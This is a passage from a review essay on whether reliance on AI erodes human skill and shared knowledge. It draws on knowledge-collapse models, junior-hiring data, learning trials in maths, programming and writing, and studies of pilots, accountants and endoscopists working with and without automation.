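P(general) and P(specific) are the chances of getting each estimate right, and *a* and *b* add up to 1. Specific knowledge has no term of its own in the model, on the assumption that it is worthless to someone who lacks the general knowledge to interpret it. For example, a doctor who sees every symptom but doesn't know what causes them can't treat the patient.

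In the model, effort produces two pieces of information, called signals: a private signal about the person's own case, and a public signal that adds a little to the general knowledge everybody in the community will use later. When the history teacher works out why a student's essay went wrong, the private signal helps with that student. The public signal, if the teacher shares it, helps every colleague who teaches the topic next year. But each person adds so little to the general knowledge that, in the model, people consider only their own case when deciding how hard to work.

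This makes AI risky if it gives good advice about specific cases, because people then have less reason to make an effort, and less effort weakens the public signal. General knowledge also goes out of date, as when a new disease appears or a school changes its curriculum, so the stock shrinks unless people keep adding to it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.8. Without AI, a person gets the general matter right 90% of the time and the specific case right 80% of the time. After subtracting 0.1 for effort, the payoff is 0.66. With AI, the person stops making an effort and gets the specific case right 90% of the time, so the payoff rises to 0.83. If everyone does the same, general knowledge decays. Once people get the general matter right only 40% of the time, the payoff falls to 0.37, although the AI's advice is as good as before. Perfect advice would raise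 it only to 0.40.

Whether general knowledge shrinks or disappears depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. If a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by less than 4%, general knowledge settles at a lower level. If it reduces effort by more than 4%, a community that starts below a certain level of general knowledge eventually loses all of it, because people who know little gain little from studying their own cases. That level rises as the AI becomes more accurate. Beyond a certain accuracy, general knowledge disappears no matter how much the community starts with. The paper's term for this is knowledge collapse.

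A response of 4% is large. At that rate, a teacher who got 10% less benefit from reading essays closely would put about a third less effort into it. Nobody has measured the figure for teachers, and *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out that the model comes with no estimate for anyone else either.

### Should AI be less accurate?

In the model, people are best off when AI is fairly accurate but not too accurate. Acemoglu and his co-authors therefore consider a regulator that adds random noise to the AI's advice. If the stock of general knowledge is already too low, the regulator suppresses the advice completely until the stock recovers, then permanently limits how accurate the advice can be. If the stock starts high enough, only the limit is needed.

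This would be hard to defend in a school, because a grading system that is wrong more often than it needs to be gives some students the wrong score to keep their teachers alert. Kallel and El Louadi call the remedy politically infeasible, and they are probably right. Showing teachers the AI's score only after they have read the essay wouldn't be enough. People in the model choose how hard to work before they see the advice, and they slack off because they know it is coming. The school would also have to require teachers to give their own scores.

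Sharing knowledge better is a more attractive option. In the model, it always makes people better off. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, gives professional networks and public forums as examples. However, the returns diminish quickly. For large communities, the highest AI accuracy at which shared knowledge can survive grows only with the logarithm of the community's size, so doubling that limit takes something like a community of 10,000 people instead of 100.

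Kallel and El Louadi also think people may use the effort they save to work on harder problems and share what they learn. If people did this systematically, the central mechanism would fail. The evidence that shared knowledge is declining is also ambiguous. On Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT came out. Programmers may now reason less in public, or they may share the same reasoning in private chats and company documents, where researchers can't count it.

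Another objection is that AI can produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues accept this for fields where a machine can check the answer, such as games and formal proofs. A claim about why students misunderstand the causes of a war is harder for a machine to check. When they add a steady supply of machine-made knowledge to the model, the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero, though more accurate advice still reduces it.

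In the blog post *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model is the same. They all live for one period, and none of them has the job of maintaining what the community knows. Real communities include older people who have spent decades learning and now mainly teach others. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in human evolution stopped having children but helped the young survive. Such people keep adding to general knowledge even when beginners lose interest, so it can't fall to zero.

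Robbins is right about the mathematics, because a steady supply of knowledge from old experts works just like a steady supply from machines. Teaching has plenty of such experts, including teacher educators, textbook authors and senior examiners, but the next generation of them will come from today's beginners. A system can run for years on skills that nobody is replacing, as Bainbridge warned about automated plants.

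Acemoglu and colleagues say that strict professional standards, such as minimum years of medical training, keep effort from falling too far. Compulsory teacher training should do the same, so a complete collapse of knowledge about teaching seems unlikely. Teachers also learn a lot about their students by being in the classroom. These protections are weaker for grading, because a training requirement doesn't affect how closely a teacher reads essays ten years later, and usually nobody checks.

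### Expertise as a shared pasture

In *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, Lovett (2026) puts more of the blame on employers. The paper's title, which is almost the same as Kallel and El Louadi's, alludes to Garrett Hardin's 1968 argument that herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains by adding another animal, while all of them share the loss of grass. Lovett thinks employers could treat a profession's pool of experts the same way.

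A law firm that replaces its junior lawyers with AI keeps all the savings, but the whole profession shares the resulting shortage of trained lawyers, because the firm can still hire experienced lawyers whom other firms trained. If every firm does this, nobody trains the next generation. The shortage takes a long time to appear, because the experienced lawyers on the market today trained 5 to 20 years ago. Lovett estimates that if firms began cutting junior jobs in 2023, experienced people would become scarce between about 2030 and 2045.

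Firms have always had a reason to train too few people, since trained workers can leave for a competitor. Lovett argues that the problem stayed manageable by accident, because firms needed juniors to do the junior work and the juniors learned while doing it. AI could remove that need. Juniors can pay for their own training by accepting lower wages, but in Ide's model some can't pay enough because wages can't fall below zero.

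Lovett sets three conditions for the argument to apply to an occupation:

1. AI does the tasks through which beginners used to learn.
2. Beginners can't easily learn the same things outside the job, for instance at a university.
3. Employers depend on a shared pool of experts, can't keep others from hiring out of it, and can run it down by cutting junior positions.

The argument also assumes that AI still needs expert supervision. If it doesn't, the problem is unemployment, not a shortage of experts. Where these assumptions hold, Lovett expects the greatest danger in occupations with weak regulation, weak professional associations, few visible disasters when experts fail, and work that employers can easily split into tasks for AI. Software engineering is more exposed than medicine. Lovett presents profession-wide loss of expertise as a prediction and says that most professions show no sign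 of it yet. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom also found many communities that managed shared resources well, so the ruin of Hardin's pasture isn't inevitable.

Teaching meets the first condition in part. AI can plan lessons and grade essays, and nothing stops trainee teachers from letting it, but it can't teach a class for them. Teaching also meets the second in part, since universities teach some of the job but trainees still need practice in real schools. Whether it meets the third depends on the employer, which is often public. If a city runs all its schools, a teacher who moves from one to another still works for the city. The city therefore keeps most of the benefit of having trained them, and has less reason to free-ride than a law firm does. A small private school, or a state school that controls its own budget, is in much the same position as the firm.

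Public employers may neglect mentoring for a different reason. A politician who cuts it to save money this year will probably be out of office when the shortage of good teachers arrives. Bad grading also causes no visible disaster, unlike a plane crash or a botched operation, so there would be less public pressure to act. On the other hand, many countries license teachers, and teachers' unions are often strong enough to resist cuts. It is hard to say which factors are stronger overall, but there is less reason to worry about teaching than about software or law.

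### What has happened to junior jobs

Ide and Lovett both rely on studies of hiring, which suggest that something has changed for young workers in some occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues analysed payroll records covering millions of American workers. Lovett reports their finding that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers between October 2022 and September 2025, after accounting for shocks to particular firms. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same occupations grew by more than 8%. Hosseini and Lichtinger, whom Ide cites, found that firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9% relative to firms that didn't, while senior employment was unaffected.

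Other studies have found different effects. Johnston and Makridis found gains in jobs and pay for younger workers. De Souza found that AI in Brazil seemed to displace young office workers while helping production workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had spread widely through Danish workplaces and changed how people organised their tasks, but had hardly any measurable effect on earnings. The American figures are striking, but they cover less than three years and don't show that the decline will last or spread.

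They also don't test Ide's mechanism directly. The mechanism depends on whom juniors end up working with, so it could operate without a fall in junior jobs, and such a fall wouldn't be enough to show it. Ide mentions press reports that graduates are taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, but calls these anecdotal. A proper test would follow young workers between employers and measure how good their mentors were.

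Hiring figures would be even less informative about teachers. Schools need roughly one adult per class no matter how good the AI is, so a country could hire as many new teachers as before while those teachers learned much less about planning and grading. Lovett describes the same possibility in other professions, where juniors keep their jobs but skip the struggle that would have made them experts.

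## Experiments that take the AI away

Randomized trials can directly measure how much a beginner learns on the job, which hiring figures can't show. People practise a task with or without AI, and then everyone takes a test without it.

Some of these trials found losses and others found gains. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, compared their own results with 22 other estimates from 13 randomized trials and found an average gain of 0.18 SD. That average is a poor guide to the effect of using an ordinary chatbot, because many of the trials used systems that researchers had adapted for teaching.

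### Trials that found a loss

The best-known trial took place in Turkish high schools in 2023–24. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024) ran study sessions for nearly a thousand students on maths they had already covered in class. The students first worked on practice problems with their notes and textbook, then took an exam with no help. During practice, one group could also use GPT Base, a GPT-4 chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another group could use GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but drew on teachers' input to give hints instead of answers. The rest had no AI.

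With GPT Base, which gave answers, students' practice grades were 48% higher than without AI, but their exam grades were 17% lower. With GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead, practice grades were 127% higher and most of the harm on the exam disappeared. But students who used GPT Tutor still did no better on the exam than classmates who had only a textbook.

Students with GPT Base often just asked for the answer. According to The Hechinger Report, the chatbot solved only about half the problems correctly, and its method was wrong 42% of the time. Some students may therefore have learned bad methods (mis-skilling) in addition to missing practice. The errors also make the two tools harder to compare, because GPT Tutor had the teachers' input and probably made fewer mistakes.

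Errors by the AI can't be the whole explanation, though. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave their AI the correct solutions in advance, and people who lost access to it still did worse than people who never had it. They recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments. In the largest, everyone practised on 11 fraction problems, and some people had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The AI then disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems. People who had lost the AI solved 71% of them and the others solved 77%, a difference of 0.20 SD. A similar experiment on reading comprehension found a larger gap, 76% against 89%.

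In the remaining experiment, also on fractions, people who had used AI got 57% and those who hadn't got 74%, but this gap is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and people who were bad at fractions could pass that check by copying from the AI. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it. The larger experiment fixed this problem by testing everyone before the AI was available.

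Liu and colleagues also argue that AI makes people give up more easily. In the reading experiment, people who had lost the AI skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% for the others. In the largest experiment the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People also lost no money by skipping, because pay didn't depend on right answers.

These experiments can't have measured skill decay, because adults don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes. The people without AI had just warmed up on 11 problems, while many of those with AI had copied answers. Working by hand may also feel tedious right after a machine has done the same work in seconds, which is one explanation Liu and colleagues suggest.

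The programming trial by Anthropic, described earlier, is closer to learning on the job. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made code that helps a program do several things at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. Everyone could search the web, and half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution. They took the quiz immediately afterwards.

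This trial and the Turkish one both have a headline figure of 17%, but their effects differ greatly in size. In Turkey, exam grades were 17% below the comparison group's average, which Contractor and Reyes report as 0.19 SD. The programmers' average quiz scores, as Anthropic reports them, differed by 17 percentage points, or 0.74 SD. With so few programmers, the true effect could be much smaller.

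More than half of these programmers had at least seven years' experience, and the AI group scored lower at every level of experience. So never-skilling is a danger for experienced workers as well as for people starting their careers. An experienced teacher who takes on a new subject is in a similar position.

The programmers with AI didn't finish significantly faster. Some spent as much as 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap in quiz scores was largest on debugging, or finding and explaining errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI had to fix more errors of their own, a median of three compared with one in the AI group. If they are right, using AI deprived the programmers of practice that people need to check its work.

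### Trials that found a gain

In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result with job application cover letters. They taught 2,238 adults five principles of professional writing, such as keeping it short and making it easy to read. Some then practised by rewriting a bad letter alone, some used an AI tool that rewrote the letter instantly, and some didn't practise. Finally, everyone rewrote a different letter without AI.

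People who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, by 0.38 SD, and by 0.41 SD a day later. The AI group had also worked less, typing about a quarter as much during practice.

In a further experiment, some people could read a letter that the AI had rewritten but couldn't edit it. They improved as much as the people who used the tool, so most of the learning seems to have come from seeing the example. Lira and colleagues also compared the tool with 49 professional editors, who had 25 years' experience on average and both rewrote and commented on people's letters. People who practised with AI later wrote letters that were 0.20 SD better than those of people who had help from an editor.

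These gains are less impressive than they look. Practising alone was a weak alternative, since a day later the people who had done it wrote no better than those who hadn't practised. GPT-4o also scored the letters on the same five principles the tool applied. When human readers chose between pairs of letters, they only slightly preferred those by people who had practised with AI to those by people who had practised alone, and they showed no preference between the AI group and the group with editors.

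Contractor and Reyes tested a broader kind of learning. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. About two-thirds of the students allowed to use it did so, nearly always choosing ChatGPT with GPT-4o. All the students then took a short multiple-choice test without AI. A week later they took another test and wrote another essay, both without AI.

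Students with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test and 5.1 points higher a week later, each a gain of 0.27 SD. Their later essays were also clearer and more relevant to the question. Students with AI access were more likely to break the rules during the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this cheating could explain about a third of the immediate gain. Cheating is less likely to explain the later gain, because it comes from a different set of questions.

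Fischer, Rau and Rilke also found that unrestricted access to AI can help. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* summarises their experiment, in which 334 university students prepared for an economics exam with either a textbook alone or a textbook and a GPT-4 tutor. Contractor and Reyes put the gain from the tutor at 0.34 standard deviations.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the main trials. A minus sign means that people who practised with AI did worse without it than people who never had it.

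| Trial | People | Task | AI | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 high-school students | Maths review | GPT-4 | Same session | −0.19 SD with answers; most of the harm gone with hints |
| Liu and colleagues | 1,222 adults | Fractions; reading | GPT-5 | At once | −0.20 SD (largest fractions experiment); −0.42 SD (reading) |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | Unfamiliar code package | GPT-4o | At once | −0.74 SD |
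| Lira and colleagues | 2,238 adults (main experiment) | Cover letters | Rewriting tool | At once; a day later | +0.38 SD; +0.41 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 undergraduates | Unfamiliar topic | Mostly GPT-4o | At once; a week later | +0.27 SD both times |

People learned from the cover-letter tool even though it did the whole task, so doing the whole task doesn't by itself explain why AI harms learning. A better explanation is that people can learn how to do some kinds of work from a finished example, but not others. A student who sees that 5/6 − 1/3 is 1/2 can't learn from the answer how to use common denominators, whereas anyone who reads a good cover letter can copy its short sentences and clear layout. For this reason, Lira and colleagues doubt that their result would carry over to maths or programming.

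People don't learn from even a good example unless they study it. The programmers could read all the code the AI wrote for them, but the four who delegated everything averaged only 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, about the same as people without AI. The two who had the AI write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code averaged 86%. Those who typed out the AI's code by hand learned no more than those who pasted it. In the cover-letter experiment, by contrast, people who saw only the example had little to do except read it, and they had just learned what to look for.

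People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so these patterns are only suggestive. In the largest experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61% of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. Those who had the AI but said they ignored it solved 89%. Ignoring the AI wouldn't have improved their maths, so they were probably better at it or more motivated from the start, even though a short test beforehand had found no significant difference. The people who asked for hints could also have started with these advantages.

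The Turkish trial is better evidence for hints because the researchers decided who got which tool. A three-month study of chess clubs also compared two kinds of AI help. Knowledge at Wharton reports that players who could ask for help whenever they liked improved by 30%, while those who got help automatically at moments the system chose improved by 64%. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the damage came from asking for help with problems that were difficult but within the player's reach. Both groups used AI, so these figures don't show whether either improved more than it would have without AI.

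People also used the time AI saved in different ways. In the Middlebury experiment, students with AI worked for as long as the others, but spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. They had little else to do during the session. Contractor and Reyes warn that students elsewhere may use AI to finish sooner. They cite a study by Strömberg and colleagues in which AI raised homework scores but lowered exam results, with the losses concentrated among students who got high homework scores unusually quickly.

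Incentives may matter too. The Middlebury students could win money for correct test answers, and Lira and colleagues also rewarded good writing on the test. Shen and Tamkin paid the programmers a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could, while the people doing fractions earned the same however many they solved. None of these trials varied the incentives, so we don't know how much they contributed. But a teacher who uses AI to finish grading quickly has more in common with the programmers than with the Middlebury students.

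The tests also measured different things. People can learn facts about gene editing from clear explanations, so reading more of them should raise a multiple-choice score. Debugging and doing fractions are skills that people mostly improve by going through the steps and making mistakes.

If the same holds for teachers, AI scores should be among the worst things to learn from. A bare B on an essay shows as little of the reasoning behind it as 1/2 does. A lesson plan is more like a cover letter, because a new teacher can see how somebody put it together. These trials therefore give some support to Andrew Old's case for ready-made lessons. AI feedback that explains what is wrong with an essay probably falls somewhere in between, if the teacher reads both the feedback and the essay.

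### What people thought they had learned

In Lira and colleagues' experiment, people who practised with AI learned more than those who practised alone, but they rated their own learning and writing skill about the same as the other participants rated theirs. When the researchers described the experiment to 150 other people, 65% predicted that practising alone would teach more.

Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*, reports that how much the Turkish students thought they had learned also didn't match their exam results. The programmers judged their learning more accurately. Those without AI correctly said they had learned more, and some in the AI group admitted they had been lazy or had gaps in their understanding.

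Experience with the tool may help people judge its effect. The Middlebury students who could use AI estimated that it had raised their score a week later by 3.8 percentage points, close to the actual 5.1. Those who had worked without it guessed that it would have raised theirs by 25 points. But access to AI made no clear difference to how much students thought they knew about the topic.

So people can underestimate what they learn with AI as well as overestimate it. This partly supports the idea that a loss of skill stays hidden, since people can fail to notice even a fairly large effect on themselves. Results achieved with the AI can't replace a test without it. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* found that performance with AI help led to overestimates of how well the same people would do on their own.

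Knowing about the problem may not be enough to avoid it. The chess study was partly about why students rely too much on AI even when they understand that it hurts their progress. One of its researchers compared this overreliance to telling yourself you'll eat just one of something.

### How far these results apply

All the losses in the table were measured within minutes of people losing the AI, while both studies that retested people later found lasting gains. Some of the harm might therefore fade overnight. Contractor and Reyes mention another study, by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, in which people who had learned to program with AI were still 0.41 SD ahead a week later. But Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed a lasting loss.

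Most of the trials were also short. A session of fifteen minutes or an hour can't show whether small losses add up over a year of work, or whether people learn to use the AI more sensibly. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no significant difference between short and long programmes. But it covers university teaching, where somebody has usually planned how students will use the AI. A school that gives teachers a grading tool to save time may not plan how they will use it.

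AI models have improved a great deal since GPT-4 came out in 2023. GPT-4o followed in 2024 and GPT-5 in 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 can often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Better models make fewer mistakes, so a repeat of the Turkish trial would probably expose students to fewer bad methods. But better models also leave people with less to do. Shen and Tamkin expect more harm from AI agents, which carry out whole tasks by themselves, because people don't have to think about what to ask. The combined results showed no significant difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but both models are now old and neither worked like a modern agent.

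It is also getting harder to keep the comparison group in a trial from using AI. In an early version of the programming trial, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter instructions. Shen and Tamkin then switched to a service that let them record people's screens. Liu and colleagues asked people not to use outside help, but worked with an online panel. If some of the comparison group copied answers from another chatbot during the test, the real loss was larger than the one they measured.

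*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments can measure whether people learn, but only in small groups, while AI companies' usage records cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they can do alone. Competitive programming partly avoids this problem because its top contests take place in person and ban AI. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a practice website from 2018 to 2025 and matched them to lists of qualifiers for those contests. The results fit the idea that qualifiers used AI to add to their practice, while people who used it to replace practice tended not to qualify. But the programmers chose for themselves how to use AI, so the most talented may simply have had better habits.

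None of these experiments tested whether people lose a skill they have used at work for years. The programmers were experienced, but not with Trio, and the adults doing fractions had probably not practised them regularly since school. The experiments therefore give good reason to worry about never-skilling among new teachers, but very little evidence about skill decay among experienced ones.

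## What happened to pilots, accountants and endoscopists who worked with automation

The best evidence about skill decay in experienced workers comes from outside teaching. Researchers have studied how airline pilots, accountants, and doctors who check bowels for early signs of cancer managed without automation after months or years of working with it.

### Airline pilots without their computer

Airline pilots can enter a whole route into a flight management computer before take-off, which then tracks the plane's position and works out what to do at each point. To see how pilots manage without this help, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, nearly three-quarters of them in planes with such a computer.

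All the pilots had trained thoroughly in flying by hand, but only two still sometimes practised without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows a pilot how to steer. The group flew well anyway. On the way in to the airport, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 15% of cases with both systems off and in 8% with full automation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots were a bit rusty but had mostly kept the skill.

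The pilots did much worse at navigation. Without the computer, they had to find their way by radio beacons, which all of them had learned to do but none still practised. Fifteen of the 16 could tune in a beacon and fly to it. But seven misjudged the point where they had to break off the landing, six failed to fly the heading printed on the chart, and three descended too low. Only one pilot made no navigation errors. Nearly all of them could still work the equipment, so they seem to have had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

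The pilots also struggled to diagnose instrument failures. The researchers had secretly turned off the automatic warnings. When one altimeter started to lag, all 16 pilots noticed a problem, but the five who didn't check the other altimeters, which still worked, strayed from their altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 set off the stall warning, and one set it off 13 times. Pilots who sometimes practised with puzzling readings in refresher courses did no better, perhaps because the courses cover only a few familiar failures.

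Macnamara and colleagues overstate the evidence when they describe these results as major declines in cognitive skill. Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots, and they didn't test any pilots who still navigated by beacon. Even a pilot in full practice might have failed some of the same tasks. The best sign of decay is that the pilots had once trained in both hand-flying and navigation but were now much better at hand-flying.

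About every two minutes, a researcher also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their thoughts were elsewhere 20% of the time with the computer on, compared with 5% when they had to navigate themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suspect these pilots had fallen out of the habit of following what the computer was doing, and so had lost more skill. But they may have made more errors because they were distracted that day, rather than because they had lost skill.

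### Why thinking skills fade faster

In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them again. According to Casner and colleagues, the pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, doing calculations and picturing where the plane was. They had gone four months without practice at any of these tasks, so a difference in practice can't explain why some skills declined more than others.

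A more likely explanation is that some skills become automatic and others can't. Macnamara and colleagues give the example of children who count on their fingers to add 2 and 2 but as adults simply know the answer. Similarly, a pilot who has levelled the wings thousands of times no longer has to remember how. Working out a plane's position is different because the answer keeps changing. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told Inside Science. The pilot has to recall the right steps, remember which ones are done and combine the result with new readings, and forgetting one step can spoil the rest.

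Even physical skills last only if people first learn them well. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result about hand-flying may not hold for future pilots who get less training in it.

### Accountants who lost their software

Companies have to report how much value their buildings, machines and vehicles lose each year. In one northern European country, the tax rules for this differ from the accounting rules, so accountants must track the gap between the two figures for years. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied a firm there that did this work for other companies.

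The work was slow and difficult, so in 2008 the firm bought software to do it. The software did the job extremely well and produced reports that looked like the tax office's own form. The tax office, which used to send the accountants a lot of questions, now sent hardly any.

Because nothing went wrong, the accountants relied on the software more and paid less attention to the task. They rarely used the function that explained its calculations. The supplier updated the software whenever the law changed, so the accountants lost interest in keeping up with the law. An accountant whom the researchers call Amy often stopped paying attention during training. The accountants were legally responsible for the reports but sent them off without really checking them. When the tax office had a question, another accountant, Mary, pasted in the answer that the software suggested.

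The less the accountants understood the task, the harder it would have been to do by hand, and the more they needed the software. They didn't notice, because they never had to do it by hand. Managers fell into a similar cycle. The software saved so much time that they saw no urgent reason to maintain the old skills. They made one accountant responsible for keeping the others informed and encouraged, but didn't require, the others to attend outside courses.

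In 2015 the firm's top managers decided to run everything on one accounting system. They got rid of the old software, and its replacement couldn't do the task. The accountant responsible for everyone's knowledge was unhappy with the decision and soon left. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking about balance sheets that didn't match. Nobody had recorded the difference between the tax and accounting figures, because the old software had always done it and the accountants hadn't known it was necessary. The firm had to call in consultants from the software's supplier.

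The accountants then relearned the task by working backwards from old files, reading the law and the software's manual, and attending training that was now compulsory. By mid-2017 they were clearly improving.

This case is a vivid example of a loss of skill that people notice only once the automation is gone, but the evidence comes from 25 interviews, with no test of anyone's skill. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues were studying automation in general and found the problem by accident. They studied only one firm, so we can't tell from their work how common such losses are.

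The accounting case also mixes two kinds of loss. An accountant called Sue joined years before the software arrived and had a lot of experience with the task, but felt unsure how to do it once the software was gone, which looks like skill decay. Amy and Mary started at about the same time as the software and never learned the hardest parts, so their experience is closer to never-skilling.

The software may still have been a good purchase. *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought the team had just been complacent. Seven years of saved time could well be worth a painful year or two of relearning. But the firm's managers hadn't chosen that trade, because they didn't know the skill was disappearing.

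### Doctors on their days without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through a patient's bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced one in late 2021 for a trial in which it came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 doctors did without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those they did in the three months afterwards, on days when they didn't use it. The doctors had almost 28 years of experience on average. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures (226 of 795) before AI was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards.

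The 95% confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true effect could be small or very large. After adjustment for differences between patients, the estimated odds ratio was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), so the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower than before. If the patients were otherwise comparable, the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found in about one of every 17 patients.

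Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes moved less across the screen when AI was also checking for growths. A doctor who gets used to waiting for AI to mark growths might search less thoroughly without it.

This is a loss of attention more than a loss of ability, and the timing also supports this. Budzyń and colleagues argue that nothing else had changed the doctors' skills, since such experienced people are unlikely to change much in a few months. That is reasonable, but it also makes it unlikely that the doctors forgot what an adenoma looks like.

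### Objections to the Polish study

The most serious objection is that the patients changed. The later group included more men, who have more adenomas, but was also slightly younger. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, but only by separating patients under 60 from the rest. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients. Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI.

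With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was no better than their rate before the AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the AI made up for only part of the lost skill. They add that trials may exaggerate the benefits of AI if the doctors in them have become worse at working without it. But fewer adenomas among the later patients would also explain the result, because detection rates both with and without the AI would have been lower even if the doctors had lost no skill.

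Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study also lacks withdrawal times, which show how long doctors spent looking as they pulled the camera out. This matters especially because the centres had become much busier. If the doctors were rushing, they would have found fewer adenomas whether or not they had used AI.

Other measures didn't fall significantly, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* relays as another reason to doubt that the doctors lost skill. The average number of adenomas per procedure went from 0.54 to 0.43, which is weak evidence against a loss because the drop was about a fifth and only narrowly missed significance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per procedure. This is more reassuring, though advanced adenomas were so rare that the study could have missed a moderate change.

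van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a kinder interpretation in a letter to the journal, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They think doctors may have moved their attention from scanning each image to other parts of the job, such as getting a clear view of the whole bowel. Nobody measured whether the doctors got better at those things. Even if they did, they would still need to scan properly on days without AI.

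Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori told their critics, including van de Sande and colleagues, that they had meant their study to generate hypotheses and that better trials should test whether the effect is real. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) also treats the result as an early signal because it comes from a single before-and-after study.

### The Norwegian trial

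The closest thing to a replication, which Mori also worked on, appeared in June 2026. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

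| Study | Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors did about as well after they stopped using the AI as before they started. The odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This is consistent with a modest loss, but probably not with a lasting one as large as the Polish estimate.

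The two results don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped completely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once the AI is removed. Their design could easily miss a temporary loss, because the doctors got back into practice during the same procedures the researchers used to test them.

The experienced Norwegians may also have been at little risk of losing their skills because they didn't rely much on the AI. It didn't help them find more polyps, and Pedersen and colleagues think some of them may have disliked it and made little use of it.

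The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI on, and their combined rate stayed fairly high after it was removed. But the doctors who did most of the procedures in that last period had found more polyps than the others from the start. After the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, hardly any gain was left. These doctors seem to have learned little from the AI, and they didn't get worse either. However, their last period came about 17 months after their first, and doctors at that stage might have improved over that time anyway. If so, the flat result could hide some never-skilling.

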